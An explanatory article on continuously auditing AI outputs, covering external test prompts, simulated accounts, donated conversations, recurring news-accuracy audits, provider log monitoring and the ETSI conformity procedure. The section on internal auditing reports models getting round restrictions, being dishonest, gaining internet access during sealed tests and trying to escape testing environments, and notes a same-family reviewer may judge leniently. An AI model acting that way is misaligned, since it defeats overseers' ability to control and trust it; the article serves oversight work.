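# Continuous auditing of AI outputs as a source of transparency

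## What continuous auditing of AI outputs means

Continuous auditing of AI outputs means repeatedly collecting an AI system's outputs and testing them against a stated standard for as long as the system is in use. Accountants developed the idea in the late 1980s for computerised business records, and researchers began to adapt it to AI in earnest around 2022. It aims to catch faults early and to give regulators, customers and the public a view of systems that their makers can alter at any time.

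Suppose a bank puts a chatbot on its website in January, after an outside auditor has asked it several thousand questions and found that it explains overdraft fees correctly and treats customers alike. The bank rents the language model behind the chatbot from a provider, a company that develops models or serves them to others. In March the provider adjusts the model but keeps its name. The website looks the same and the January report is still on file, but the report now describes a system that customers no longer use, and nobody outside the provider knows this.

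*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) documents a similar case. Facchini built a mock investment tool in which language models read a startup pitch and a founder's profile, then chose whether to invest and how much. Within each study, only the founder's name and university varied, so a consistent gap in funding pointed to bias. Facchini ran the test in September 2025, in September 2026 and again five weeks later, with 248,400 queries in all. Of the four models in the first round, providers had retired two within the year and withdrawn a third from the channel that Facchini used. The fourth was still available under its old name, but its pattern of bias had changed significantly. The extra money for graduates of elite universities had shrunk to about four fifths of its earlier size. The first audit's figure was therefore out of date, and nothing in the model's responses indicated the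 change. New York City has required employers since July 2023 to commission independent bias audits of automated hiring tools, and an audit result there can serve as evidence for up to a year.

### One-off and continuous audits

An audit is a systematic check of an AI system against a stated claim, rule or standard. *Auditing AI*, a 2026 book from MIT Press, similarly defines it as a "rigorous and systematic evaluation of the core claims, expectations ..." that apply to a system (quoted in Diakopoulos, 2026, *Auditing AI Behavior*).

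The choice of standard can decide an audit's result. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts have used to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found racial disparities in the tool's false positives, the people rated likely to reoffend who did not. The developer replied that the tool met a different test of fairness called calibration, which requires a given score to carry the same risk of reoffending in every group. Both sides used the same underlying data, and neither result refuted the other.

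Audits also differ in what the auditor examines. *Auditing algorithms* (2022), from the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a group of four British regulators with digital remits, describes three types. A governance audit covers policies and paperwork, a technical audit covers code, data and method, and an empirical audit measures a system's effects from its inputs and outputs. In most of the AI literature, "output audit" means an empirical audit, which judges a system by what it produces without looking at its internals. Britain's advertising regulator carried one out by creating digital avatars of children to see whether gambling advertisements reached them.

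A one-off audit examines one version of a system at one point in time. A continuous audit repeats automatically while the system is in use, either on a schedule or after set events such as the release of a new model. Repeated audits are useful because models can change often. DRCF noted in 2022 that companies retrain some machine-learning models every week or even every day, and that earlier performance figures may not hold afterwards.

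The line between auditing and monitoring is less settled. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) reserves "monitoring" for real-time checks and treats auditing as mainly a review of past behaviour. Accountants distinguish the two by who does the work. In the Institute of Internal Auditors' *Continuous Auditing and Monitoring* (2025), managers monitor their own controls, and an independent audit function audits them. The accountants' distinction is more useful when the goal is transparency. A provider that checks its own chatbot every hour but shows nobody the results is monitoring it well, but its customers learn nothing from the checks.

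### What the auditor can reach

How much an audit can establish depends on the auditor's access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of access, and Vadlamani and colleagues set out which kinds different auditors usually get.

| Access | What the auditor gets | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Can send inputs and read outputs, and nothing more | Outside researchers, civil society groups, ordinary users |
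| Grey-box | Black-box access plus some internal signals, such as the probabilities of output tokens (the words or word pieces that a model writes) | Trusted third-party auditors, some regulators |
| White-box | The model's weights (the numbers that training has set) and its internal computations | The provider's own teams, some regulators |
| Outside-the-box | Documents and data about training, deployment and governance, including the provider's own test results | Depends on law or on the provider's consent |

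Outside-the-box access is separate from the other three kinds. An auditor may have detailed documentation of how a company trained its model without being able to query it, or the reverse.

Most external audits rely on black-box access, usually through an endpoint, which is an address where one provider serves one model to programs that query it. Researchers dispute whether this access is enough for a serious audit, but it makes tests easy to repeat. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that an auditor can easily put the same case to an AI system many times, which is harder to do with a firm's human hiring practices. Black-box tests also do not depend on a model's internals, so when a provider replaces a model, the auditor can put the same questions to its successor and compare the answers.

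### From ledgers to language models

Financial auditors traditionally tested samples of transactions, often months after they took place. By the 1980s, companies kept many of those records in databases that changed all day. *Continuous Auditing of Database Applications* (Groomer and Murthy, 1989, reprinted 2018) proposed embedded audit modules, sections of code inside a company's own programs that would capture information of interest to auditors as it arose. An auditor could then read the captured records through a separate interface.

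Two years later, *The Continuous Audit of Online Systems* (Vasarhelyi and Halper, 1991, reprinted 2018) described the Continuous Process Auditing System, which AT&T Bell Laboratories had developed for the company's internal auditors. *CPAS/CCM experiences* (Vasarhelyi, 1996) explains how it worked. The software took copies of the reports that a large system, such as a billing system, already produced. It extracted numbers from them, including bills due, bills held back because of errors, and dollars billed, and checked these against one another. Dollars billed, for example, should equal the value of the invoices received, minus those that failed checks, adjusted for any change in the invoices held over. A discrepancy above a threshold set off an alarm. Minor alarms concerned the audit software itself, others went to operating managers or to the auditor, and the most serious went to top management.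 The system could run tests every day that auditors would normally perform once a year.

Vasarhelyi also noted that starting continuous auditing took more work than a traditional audit, and that most organisations probably lacked the data and experience to know where to set an alarm threshold.

Accountants have proposed several definitions of continuous auditing, and none has become standard. *Principles of Analytic Monitoring for Continuous Assurance* (Vasarhelyi, Alles and Kogan, 2018) quotes one from a joint 1999 study by the Canadian and American institutes of accountants. Under this definition, independent auditors give written assurance on a matter that a company's management is responsible for, in a series of reports issued as the relevant events happen or shortly afterwards.

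Minkkinen, Laine and Mäntymäki (2022) applied the idea to AI. They define continuous auditing of AI as a "(nearly) real-time electronic support system for auditors" that automatically and continuously checks an AI system for consistency with relevant norms and standards. They deliberately left out the word "principles", because someone must turn a principle such as fairness into a specific norm before software can test for it. The main difference from bookkeeping is that a chatbot's reply has no equivalent of the equation that must balance in a billing system, so somebody first has to decide what counts as a failure and how to recognise one.

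The three researchers then asked how many existing tools and frameworks for auditing AI suited continuous use. They scored 35 publications, giving one point for each of six criteria:

- the audit repeats regularly
- it runs automatically
- it works in real time or close to it
- it includes a process for collecting data
- it judges against criteria fixed beforehand
- it addresses legal requirements

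Seven publications scored five or six points, ten scored three or four, and eighteen scored two or fewer. Regular repetition, which gives continuous auditing its name, was the rarest of the six features. The count of seven in the top group seems too high, because it includes capAI, a procedure for showing conformity with the EU's AI Act that uses an internal review protocol, a scorecard and a data sheet rather than a test that runs every night. The researchers selected publications through targeted searches, not a systematic review, and called their conclusions provisional.

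They expected continuous auditing to serve mainly internal auditors, since it needs continuous access to the system. That made sense for software a company builds and runs itself, but it makes less sense for rented models. Facchini points out that a company using a rented model neither changes it nor sees when it changes, so its internal auditors may be little better placed than an outsider with a paid account. The 2022 article also raised the problem of who checks an automated auditor if it is itself opaque, and recommended keeping such systems relatively simple.

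Two years later, Waltersdorfer, Sabou and colleagues (2024) published *AuditMAI*, an early design for the necessary infrastructure. They start from the questions an auditor wants answered and work back to the records a system must keep. Their process has four steps: set the scope, arrange the collection of records, collect them while the system runs, then analyse and report. They drew the requirements from two projects, one with a federal agency that used machine learning to extract key facts from environmental permits, the other with small companies that pooled health data. An auditor in the first project might ask how the software's average confidence in its extractions changed over time. An auditor in the second might ask whether the platform had checked users' consent as it collected their data. Waltersdorfer and colleagues built a prototype of part of the design but left a full evaluation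 to later work, and neither project involved a chatbot. ETSI, a European standards body, has since written a specification for continuous auditing.

### Why the same question gets different answers

A chatbot's answers to the same question vary even when nobody has changed the system, which complicates repeated testing.

One cause is sampling. A language model produces text one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Identical questions therefore get answers that differ in wording and sometimes in substance. A chatbot that gets a question about fees wrong one time in twenty has about a 60 percent chance of answering it correctly ten times in a row.

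Hardware and server load add a smaller amount of variation. Computers round numbers as they add them up, so the order of the additions affects the last digits. That order can depend on the type of chip and on how many other users' requests the server is processing in the same batch. The difference usually has no visible effect, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, it can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different token. This can happen even when the user has turned random sampling off.

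Other variation comes from people's decisions. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the provider, or the company deploying the chatbot, places before the user's message, usually out of the user's sight. Editing one sentence of it can change what the chatbot refuses to discuss while the model stays the same. Updates change more than the prompt, and Facchini separates them into two kinds. In version drift, the provider keeps the model but serves it differently, for instance with new safety filters or default settings. In product drift, the provider retires the model, replaces it or redirects requests to another one.

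Because an AI system's answers vary randomly, a single changed answer is weak evidence that the system has changed. To detect an update or a new system prompt, the auditor has to compare many answers from one period with many from another.

### Three things transparency can mean

People who ask for transparency about an AI system may want to know what it does, whether it has changed, or why it behaves as it does. The investment experiment illustrates all three.

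The most direct use of an output audit is to find out what a system does. Facchini found that founders from elite universities received more money in all 16 runs across the three rounds, though this may not hold for pitches and profiles outside the test. DRCF points out that certainty about a system's output in all circumstances would require testing every possible input, which nobody can do. Casper and colleagues add that the auditor's choice of inputs can bias the results.

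A one-off audit cannot show whether a system has changed, because there are no earlier results to compare. Repeated audits can, as they did for the model whose bias had shrunk while its name stayed the same. Even then, a change in outputs does not reveal what the provider altered. To record such alterations, *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale and Suresh, 2026) proposes a tamper-evident ledger of a model's history, from training runs to approvals, so that an organisation can reconstruct what changed, when, and who authorised it. The ledger helps outsiders only if the organisation lets them read it.

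The cause of a system's behavior is the hardest thing to learn from its outputs. According to DRCF, an empirical audit can find a problem but does not generally reveal its cause or remedy. Facchini mentions similar training data as one reason why many models might share a bias. This could explain the preference for elite universities, but it would be hard to confirm by sending the models more pitches. To test it, an auditor would need to examine the training data or the models' internals.

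## Auditing from outside with test prompts, simulated users and donated conversations

Outsiders can obtain a chatbot's outputs without its provider's help in four main ways. They can send it prepared questions, run accounts that imitate users, ask real users to donate their conversations, or gather complaints from the public. The provider's logs would give a fuller record, but outsiders rarely see them. Journalists and fact-checkers run several of the recurring audits of public chatbots, mostly to test how chatbots handle news.

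### Prepared test prompts

The simplest method needs only a list of prompts and an agreed way of marking the answers. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test that the American public radio network ran in the summer of 2026 with NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online and rates news sites. NewsGuard supplied 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025, with a fact check of each. For every story, the researchers wrote one neutral question (did this happen?) and one that assumed the story was true (why did this happen?). NewsGuard entered the 30 questions by hand into six popular chatbots, which produced 180 answers. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all six chatbots corrected the premise.

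NPR checked whether each answer opened with an accurate reply or a challenge to the premise, accurately analysed the premise or the sourcing at any point, and reached the right conclusion. It classed answers that did all three as debunks, those that did none as complete failures, and the rest as muddled.

About three quarters of the chatbots' 180 answers were debunks, and only 12 failed to challenge the story at all, according to *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). The failure rate is about 25 percent or about 7 percent, depending on whether partly correct answers count as failures. That choice can be hard, as with a Meta AI answer that attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine Le Point, which had never published it, and then noted in the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation.

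NPR also put the questions to four search engines, which provides a baseline for the chatbots' score. In 18 of 120 searches, the only relevant links on the first page repeated the falsehood.

Most of these tests are small because marking answers by hand is slow. A company called Forum AI ran a much larger one, described in *Introducing NewsBench*. It put 3,136 prompts to four chatbots and had experts judge 12,542 answers. On questions about the coming US midterm elections, it found a material flaw in 90 percent of answers. This figure is not comparable with NPR's, because Forum AI counted a clear partisan lean or a citation to a foreign state-controlled outlet as a flaw, as well as factual errors. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026) used the British government's website to generate 22,000 questions that citizens might ask, each with a reference answer. Software can compare a chatbot's replies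 with these answers, so an auditor can repeat the test often without paying experts each time.

Critics often object that the prompts are unrealistic. Google told NPR that the test queries were "rare" and did not represent normal use, and that many of the supposed failures gave useful context and links. NewsGuard has heard a similar complaint about its audits, which use three kinds of prompt: innocent questions, leading questions, and requests from someone who wants to produce propaganda. NewsGuard replies in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* that all three occur in practice, because some people use chatbots to confirm what they already believe and others use them to mass-produce falsehoods.

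Testing a chatbot with rare prompts shows how it responds to them, but not how often ordinary users encounter falsehoods, because that also depends on how often people ask such questions.

### The programming interface and the consumer product

An auditor can send prompts through the model's programming interface, which other companies use to build the model into their own software, or type them into the public chatbot. The two can give different answers even when both use the same model.

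An auditor who uses the programming interface usually picks a named model, writes the system prompt, and decides whether the model may search the web. The model receives no earlier conversations unless the auditor includes them. In the consumer product, the provider makes these choices. It adds its own system prompt and may also run a web search, insert details saved from past chats, or choose which of several models handles the message.

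The same mistake can therefore have different causes. In late May 2025 a Finnish broadcaster asked ChatGPT who the pope was, and ChatGPT named Francis, who had died in April. A model without web access would almost certainly give that answer if its training data ended before his death. The error is harder to excuse in a chatbot that can search the web. Microsoft's Copilot named Francis as the current pope and gave the date of his death in the same reply.

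A chatbot's answers can also vary with the user's circumstances, so an audit in one language from one location covers only a small part of what a global product does. NewsGuard lists subscription tier, location, language and earlier conversations among the things that can change the answers. A study in *Nature*, cited by NPR, found that models described China's government and leaders more favourably when researchers asked in Chinese than in English.

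Testing at scale takes much less work through the programming interface. Typing all the queries in Facchini's investment experiment by hand, at one a minute, would take one person about two years of full-time work. Software can operate a consumer chatbot through a web browser, but providers' terms of service often forbid automated use, and a redesigned page can break the script.

The right channel to test depends on the claim. A bank that rents a model should test it through the endpoint it pays for, with its own system prompt. An auditor studying what the public sees should test the public product. For example, the Media and Journalism Research Center used the free versions of eight chatbots for a study of politically sensitive topics in 15 countries.

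### Accounts that simulate users

Prompts sent from a new account cannot show how a chatbot responds to someone who has used it for months, so auditors create accounts, sometimes called sock puppets, that behave like particular kinds of people. DRCF cites a 2021 investigation in which the Wall Street Journal had 100 bots watch TikTok videos to find out what the app's algorithm would learn about them and recommend.

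With a chatbot, the auditor would build up a history of conversations instead. Suppose the auditor suspects that a chatbot gives riskier investment advice to people in debt. The auditor opens 40 accounts and holds the same scripted conversations on each for a week, except that 20 of the simulated users mention money troubles. Every account then asks the same question about savings. Graders who do not know which group an account belongs to record whether each answer recommends a risky product, and the auditor compares the two groups. Each group needs many accounts because answers vary randomly.

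The histories take days to build, and each account on a paid tier needs its own subscription. The provider may notice the accounts and close them. People consulted by DRCF also said that auditors risk legal sanctions for scraping, the automated collection of data from websites.

The script may also be unrealistic, since it contains only what the auditor thinks a person in debt would say. Diakopoulos lists AI agents as another way to collect outputs. Agents can hold more varied conversations than a fixed script allows, and they need less labour. But they also vary between runs, so some of the difference between two accounts may come from the simulated users rather than the chatbot being tested.

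### Donated conversations

Donated conversations avoid the realism problem because real people had them for their own reasons. A volunteer exports a chat history or installs a browser extension that copies conversations as they happen. The auditor removes names and other identifying details, and graders then look for the failures under study. In research on social media feeds, Diakopoulos and colleagues found that donated data represented people's experience better than simulated users did.

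Answers in donated conversations are harder to grade than answers to prepared prompts because nobody has written a reference answer. If a donor asked about a benefit claim, the grader has to work out the right answer for that person, which may depend on facts that aren't in the chat.

Donors also choose themselves, which can badly distort the results. Suppose a chatbot gives wrong answers in 5 percent of conversations, and people who notice a wrong answer are four times as likely to donate the conversation. If users notice every error, about 17 percent of the donated conversations will contain one. The auditor could reduce this bias by recruiting donors first and then collecting everything they write from then on. People who agree to this may still differ from other users, and they may ask different questions once they know somebody will read them.

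Privacy also limits the use of donated conversations. People tell chatbots about their health, employers and families, and the relatives and colleagues they mention have not agreed to the donation. Removing names may not be enough when other details identify someone.

Donated records are also weaker proof than the results of an auditor's own queries. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that evidence from those queries can be definitively attributed to the AI system. A donor could have edited a screenshot, and the auditor usually cannot repeat the conversation with the same memory and settings to check it.

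### Reports from the public

Complaints are the cheapest material to collect, and they can reveal failures that no auditor thought to test for. Auditors cannot calculate a failure rate from them, because nobody knows how many conversations went well or how many failures went unreported. A rise in complaints may mean that the chatbot got worse, that more people started using it, or that a newspaper wrote about it.

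Public registers of AI incidents have the same weakness. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor of AI incidents and hazards. One entry, *AI Chatbots Nearly Double Rate of Misinformation Spread in One Year* (2025), gives an AI-generated summary of a NewsGuard audit's findings. That entry covers a year of change across ten chatbots, while another might cover one bad answer to one person, so the number of entries is a poor measure of how often systems fail.

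Many complaints never reach an outside auditor. DuckDuckGo, a search engine that also offers AI summaries, told NPR that it asks users to flag bad answers and fixes them "continuously", but those reports go to the company. The DRCF suggested in 2022 that regulators could make it easier for the public to report harms. Complaints are most useful to an auditor as a source of new test prompts. If a user reports a wrong answer about overdraft fees, the auditor can ask the same question a hundred times and measure how often the error occurs.

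### Three recurring audits

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC have published one of the largest audits of chatbots' answers about news. The BBC ran the first round alone, collecting answers in December 2024. In the second round, reported in the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions. The questions came from real audiences and included whether Viktor Orbán was a dictator and how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake.

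Journalists marked 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and editorialising (adding a point of view absent from the cited source). They found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31 percent. Gemini did far worse than the other chatbots, with significant problems in 76 percent of its answers, mainly because of its sourcing. The four chatbots had similar rates of significant accuracy problems, from 18 to 22 percent.

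Two features of the design are reasons for caution. Every question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Few users would type this, and it may have caused some of the sourcing faults. In addition, the graders worked for the broadcasters, which were campaigning for more control over how AI companies use their content.

The change between rounds is harder to interpret than the results of either one. When the BBC compared only its own answers, the share with significant problems fell from 51 percent of 362 to 37 percent of 237. But it used paid or business versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first round and free versions in the second, and the questions also changed. The models may have improved, but the comparison cannot show by how much.

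The EBU (2025) said in its press release that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. It was still citing the October 2025 results at a United Nations side event in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

NewsGuard has repeated its audit far more often, monthly at first and quarterly by 2026. Each round tests leading chatbots on false claims then circulating in the news. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten chatbots repeated false claims 35 percent of the time in August 2025, up from 18 percent a year earlier.

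The headline omits that, over the same year, the share of prompts the chatbots declined to answer fell from 31 percent to zero, while the share they answered with a correction rose from about 51 percent to 65 percent. Because they had stopped declining to answer, the chatbots were both spreading and correcting more falsehoods. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) links the shift to updates that made chatbots answer more prompts and gave them access to the web. Among only the prompts that got an answer, the failure rate rose from about 26 percent to 35 percent, much less than a doubling.

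Scores for individual chatbots are less reliable than the average. The Decoder, a technology news site, notes that Perplexity corrected every false claim in August 2024 and repeated almost half of them a year later. A typical NewsGuard round uses ten false claims. If NewsGuard presents each one in all three prompt styles, a chatbot receives 30 prompts, and one answer changes its score by more than three percentage points.

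In January 2026 NewsGuard tested 11 chatbots on ten claims and found that they repeated falsehoods more than 28 percent of the time, according to its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). NewsGuard ran another round of the same size in May. The public page for that round names the chatbots but gives no failure rate, and readers must fill in a form to get the report.

NewsGuard's policy on naming chatbots has also limited what users can learn. For the first year it published only averages, on the grounds that the whole industry shared the problem. NewsGuard (2025) first published individual chatbots' scores in September 2025. Regulators can see from an average that a problem is widespread, but users cannot use it to choose between two products or find out which one has changed.

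Providers have not always answered such findings. A non-profit group invited ten companies to respond to a 2024 NewsGuard audit of Russian disinformation, but none did (Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, *Leading AI chatbots spread Russian disinformation narratives, new research shows*). More of them replied to NPR in 2026. Google disputed the method, Microsoft said it encourages users to check sources, and Anthropic said it welcomed independent feedback.

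The British charity Full Fact runs an audit that comes closer to continuous. Its staff put the same questions to leading AI models every day for ten weeks, and *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports the first results. Fact-checkers marked repeated answers to 22 questions by hand, on subjects ranging from simple facts to voter identification and support for asylum seekers. They needed repeated answers to judge one of their five criteria, consistency, which means whether a chatbot gives materially the same answer over time and when the question is reworded.

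Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the main falsehoods around the more sensitive questions. But chatbots sometimes gave outdated policies or figures as current, and several presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied throughout the country. Full Fact plans further reports over the following year, which will show whether these faults persist.

### Fixed or rotating prompts

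Full Fact asks the same questions every day, while NewsGuard replaces the false claims it tests as new ones spread. Fixed prompts make scores easy to compare over time, because a change in the score cannot come from a change in the questions. But they become less reliable the longer an auditor uses them.

Providers can correct the particular answers that an audit exposes. NPR shared its failed queries with Microsoft, and those queries no longer produce an AI summary in Bing. Google told NPR that some of its responses had already changed too. Repeating NPR's test with the same questions would therefore find fewer failures, even if the companies had done nothing about similar questions that NPR never asked. Full Fact takes a related risk by printing its questions and model answers in an appendix, which lets readers check its marking but could also put the answers in the training data of later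 models.

Changes in the world can also change how models answer. The right answer to a question about the pope changed in 2025, and false stories become easier to reject once somebody has investigated them. Abu-Fadel describes research by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and others in which models rejected 93 percent of false narratives that a certified fact-checker had addressed, compared with 76 percent of those that no certified fact-checker had addressed. Fact checks do not always prevent misinformation, however. Full Fact (2026) got misinformation from several models both before and after it published articles on the claims.

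Rotating prompts avoid most of this, since a provider cannot prepare for questions that have not been written yet. But one round's questions may be harder than another's. Some of the rise NewsGuard measured between 2024 and 2025 could have come from the claims circulating in August 2025, and the two averages alone do not show how much.

An auditor can combine the two approaches. Suppose an auditor writes 1,500 questions about accounts and fees for the bank's chatbot. Before testing begins, the auditor splits them at random into one fixed group of 300 and four reserve batches of 300. Each round uses the fixed group and one unused batch. Random assignment makes the groups about equally difficult, so in the first round the chatbot should have similar error rates on both. The table gives invented results for two possible second rounds.

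| Share of wrong answers | Round 1 | Round 2, if the chatbot improved | Round 2, if it learned only the fixed questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed group | 20% | 8% | 8% |
| Unused batch | 20% | 9% | 19% |

The auditor needs the unused batch to tell the two cases apart, because the fixed group gives the same result in both. If both error rates fall together, the chatbot has probably improved across the subject, but if only the fixed group improves, somebody has probably corrected those answers or the questions have reached the training data. With 300 questions in each group, chance would rarely produce a gap as large as 11 points. After finding such a gap, the auditor should replace the fixed group with a reserve batch and publish the old questions if readers would benefit.

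The auditor has to keep the reserve secret, which takes more than keeping it off the internet, because providers receive every prompt the auditor sends. A batch therefore stops being new once the auditor has used it. If the bank's fees change, the auditor also has to update the reference answers in every group or drop the affected questions from all of them.

This design suits subjects that change slowly. It works less well for breaking news, because an auditor cannot write questions about false stories that have not yet appeared. For news, the auditor can repeat each round's questions once, in the next round, alongside new ones, so that consecutive rounds share some questions. Fact checks published between rounds may make the repeated questions easier, so better answers to them would still not prove that the chatbot handles new falsehoods better. Neither design would catch a provider that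 gave the auditor's account special treatment, because that would improve answers to old and new questions equally.

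## Auditing from inside with provider logs and automated compliance checks

A provider can audit the conversations people have with its chatbot because they all pass through its servers. It does not need to invent prompts, build fake accounts or ask users to donate their chats. Unless it has promised a customer otherwise, it can keep a log, a stored record of each request and what the system did in response.

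An entry in a chatbot's log usually includes the time, the account, the model version, the system prompt, the user's messages and the answer. Logs of AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, also include the web pages they opened, the files they changed and the commands they ran. Suppose a customer asks an agent to cancel a subscription. The agent cancels the wrong one, signs up for it again and then cancels the right one. Its final message correctly states that the subscription is cancelled, so an auditor would have to read the log to find the mistaken cancellation and the new sign-up.

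Logs also show the total number of conversations, which complaints and donated chats don't, so a provider can calculate how often something happens. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an online summary of an Anthropic system card (the document the company publishes with each new model), gives some rates from automated monitoring of Claude Mythos Preview. The model got round a restriction in fewer than 0.01 percent of outputs and was clearly dishonest in fewer than 0.0002 percent. An outsider who sent a few thousand prompts would probably see neither. Yet a rate of 0.01 percent would mean a thousand cases in ten million outputs.

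A company that rents a model sees much less of its output than the provider does. The bank with the chatbot could log its own customers' conversations, but only the provider could find that the same fault had appeared at forty other firms.

### Finding a few bad cases among millions

Nobody can read millions of conversations, so auditors take samples. A random sample works best for measuring common failures. If graders mark 2,000 conversations from last month and find 60 wrong answers, the chatbot probably gets about 3 percent wrong. The same sample would almost certainly miss a failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations.

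Providers use classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as "harmless" and "suspicious", to find rare failures. A classifier can check every conversation cheaply, but it makes mistakes, and these matter more when the failure is rare. Suppose 100 conversations in a million contain a serious failure, and the classifier catches 90 percent of them while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the others. It will flag about 10,000 conversations, of which only 90 are real cases, and miss the other ten real cases. Graders who read a thousand of the unflagged conversations would be very unlikely to find any of those ten.

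Providers therefore screen in stages, with a quick filter followed by a slower, more careful review. Anthropic's Jacob Klein told CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, that classifiers pick out suspicious activity, which investigators then examine with help from Claude, the company's own model. The investigators look at many prompts and answers together because a single request is often ambiguous. A request to scan a network for weaknesses could come from an attacker or from the people who run the network.

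Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes one of the largest searches that a provider has made public. The company wanted to find every case in which its models had gained access to outside systems during tests that should have been sealed off from the internet. It searched about 481 million transcripts, largely from testing and training, for signs of internet access such as web addresses. This flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2 percent, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others of similar or worse severity.

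The method found the four known incidents again, which is useful evidence that it works, but four incidents is a small test. Claude never reviewed the other 98 percent, so the result depends on the first filter having missed nothing important. The reviewer also belonged to the same family as the models under review, and it may have judged some behaviour as leniently as they did.

Some checks run while the system is working. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company built a classifier to recognise when a model tries to escape a testing environment or unexpectedly gains internet access. When it flags an attempt, the software blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This can prevent harm that a weekly audit would only record, but outsiders learn about these attempts only if the company publishes the alerts.

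Providers publish some of what they find. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas that include fraud, surveillance and influence campaigns. Outside auditors could hardly have found these operations, because the evidence was in what particular account holders typed. The company chose the most notable cases and warns that they are not typical, so readers cannot use them to estimate how common misuse is.

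### Summaries that hide the users

Logs contain details of users' health problems, business secrets and arguments with spouses. A provider that wants to study them needs a way to do so without letting its staff read people's conversations.

Anthropic described an early system for this, called Clio, in December 2024. A language model reads each conversation and writes a short description of it, such as what the user wanted. Software converts each description into a list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings have similar numbers, and uses these to group them. A model instructed to leave out private details then writes a title and summary for each group. Clio discards groups with too few users, and another automated check looks for identifying details in the rest. An analyst can see, for example, what share of conversations concerned disputed bank charges, but not who was disputing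 them.

The minimum group size protects privacy but makes rare failures harder to find. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice to six people in unusual situations, their conversations may never form a group large enough to appear. A topic summary also does not show whether the answers were right. An auditor who sees a large group of questions about overdraft fees still has to test how well the chatbot answers them.

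Newer systems try to monitor conversations without storing them. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* that Anthropic has introduced a product for companies that combines automated monitoring for misuse with zero data retention. Zero data retention normally means that the provider does not keep a customer's prompts and answers after processing them. Many businesses have good reasons to want this, but it limits later audits. Software can check each conversation for known problems, but when someone discovers a new kind of failure, auditors cannot search past conversations for it.

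### The ETSI procedure, step by step

Providers mostly write their own rules for this kind of monitoring. In January 2026, the European standards body ETSI published a common procedure as a technical specification, *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems*. Conformity assessment means checking whether a product meets stated requirements. ETSI (2026) presents the procedure as support for the monitoring duties in the EU's AI Act, though the Act does not require companies to use it.

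In the specification's invented example, a company called ACME Support Solutions sells an assistant that summarises customers' support tickets and drafts replies for human staff. The main risk is that names, email addresses or phone numbers end up in the summaries or the system's logs. The company deals with this risk in six steps.

**Scoping.** The company collects every requirement that applies to the assistant, from laws and standards to contracts and its own policies. If two conflict, laws take priority over official standards, which take priority over industry practice and internal policy. In the example, the company draws on the EU's data protection law and the AI Act's article on accuracy and robustness to set a single requirement, which is to prevent clear-text personal data in outputs and logs.

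**Operationalization.** The company turns this requirement into something software can measure. It names the qualities at stake, here privacy and accountability, identifies the risks to them, and chooses a metric, a threshold and a method of measurement. The metric is the share of outputs and log entries in which a scanner detects personal data, which must not exceed 0.5 percent. The scanner combines a tool that recognises names with a search for patterns typical of email addresses and phone numbers. The company records all this in a machine-readable file that controls the audit software. Stakeholders, such as customers and regulators, review and approve the method at the start, and again only if the system, its data or the requirements change significantly.

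Software scans the assistant's logs and a sample of its outputs every week and whenever the company deploys a new version. The company keeps the results for 180 days.

The software compares the measured rate with the limit. In the example, the measured rate for July 2025 was 0.3 percent, below the limit of 0.5 percent, though there is some uncertainty because the rate comes from a sample.

The software produces a report that marks the requirement as passed, links to the scan results and lists the assistant's status as "conformant". If the reading had been too high, the company would have had to revoke or adjust that status.

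The company corrects any failure, and the next round of measurements shows whether the correction worked. After a pass, the company waits for the next round.

ETSI's example report gives one figure for July, although the requirement calls for weekly checks. Suppose the assistant handled the same number of tickets in each of four weeks, with weekly readings of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 percent. The average would be 0.3 percent, as in the example, even though the last week was well above the limit. A customer would need the weekly figures to see this.

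### A reading that fails

A second example in the specification is a system that forecasts sales for an online shop. The company trained it on past sales, so its forecasts may get worse if shoppers change their behavior. This kind of change in the data is called drift.

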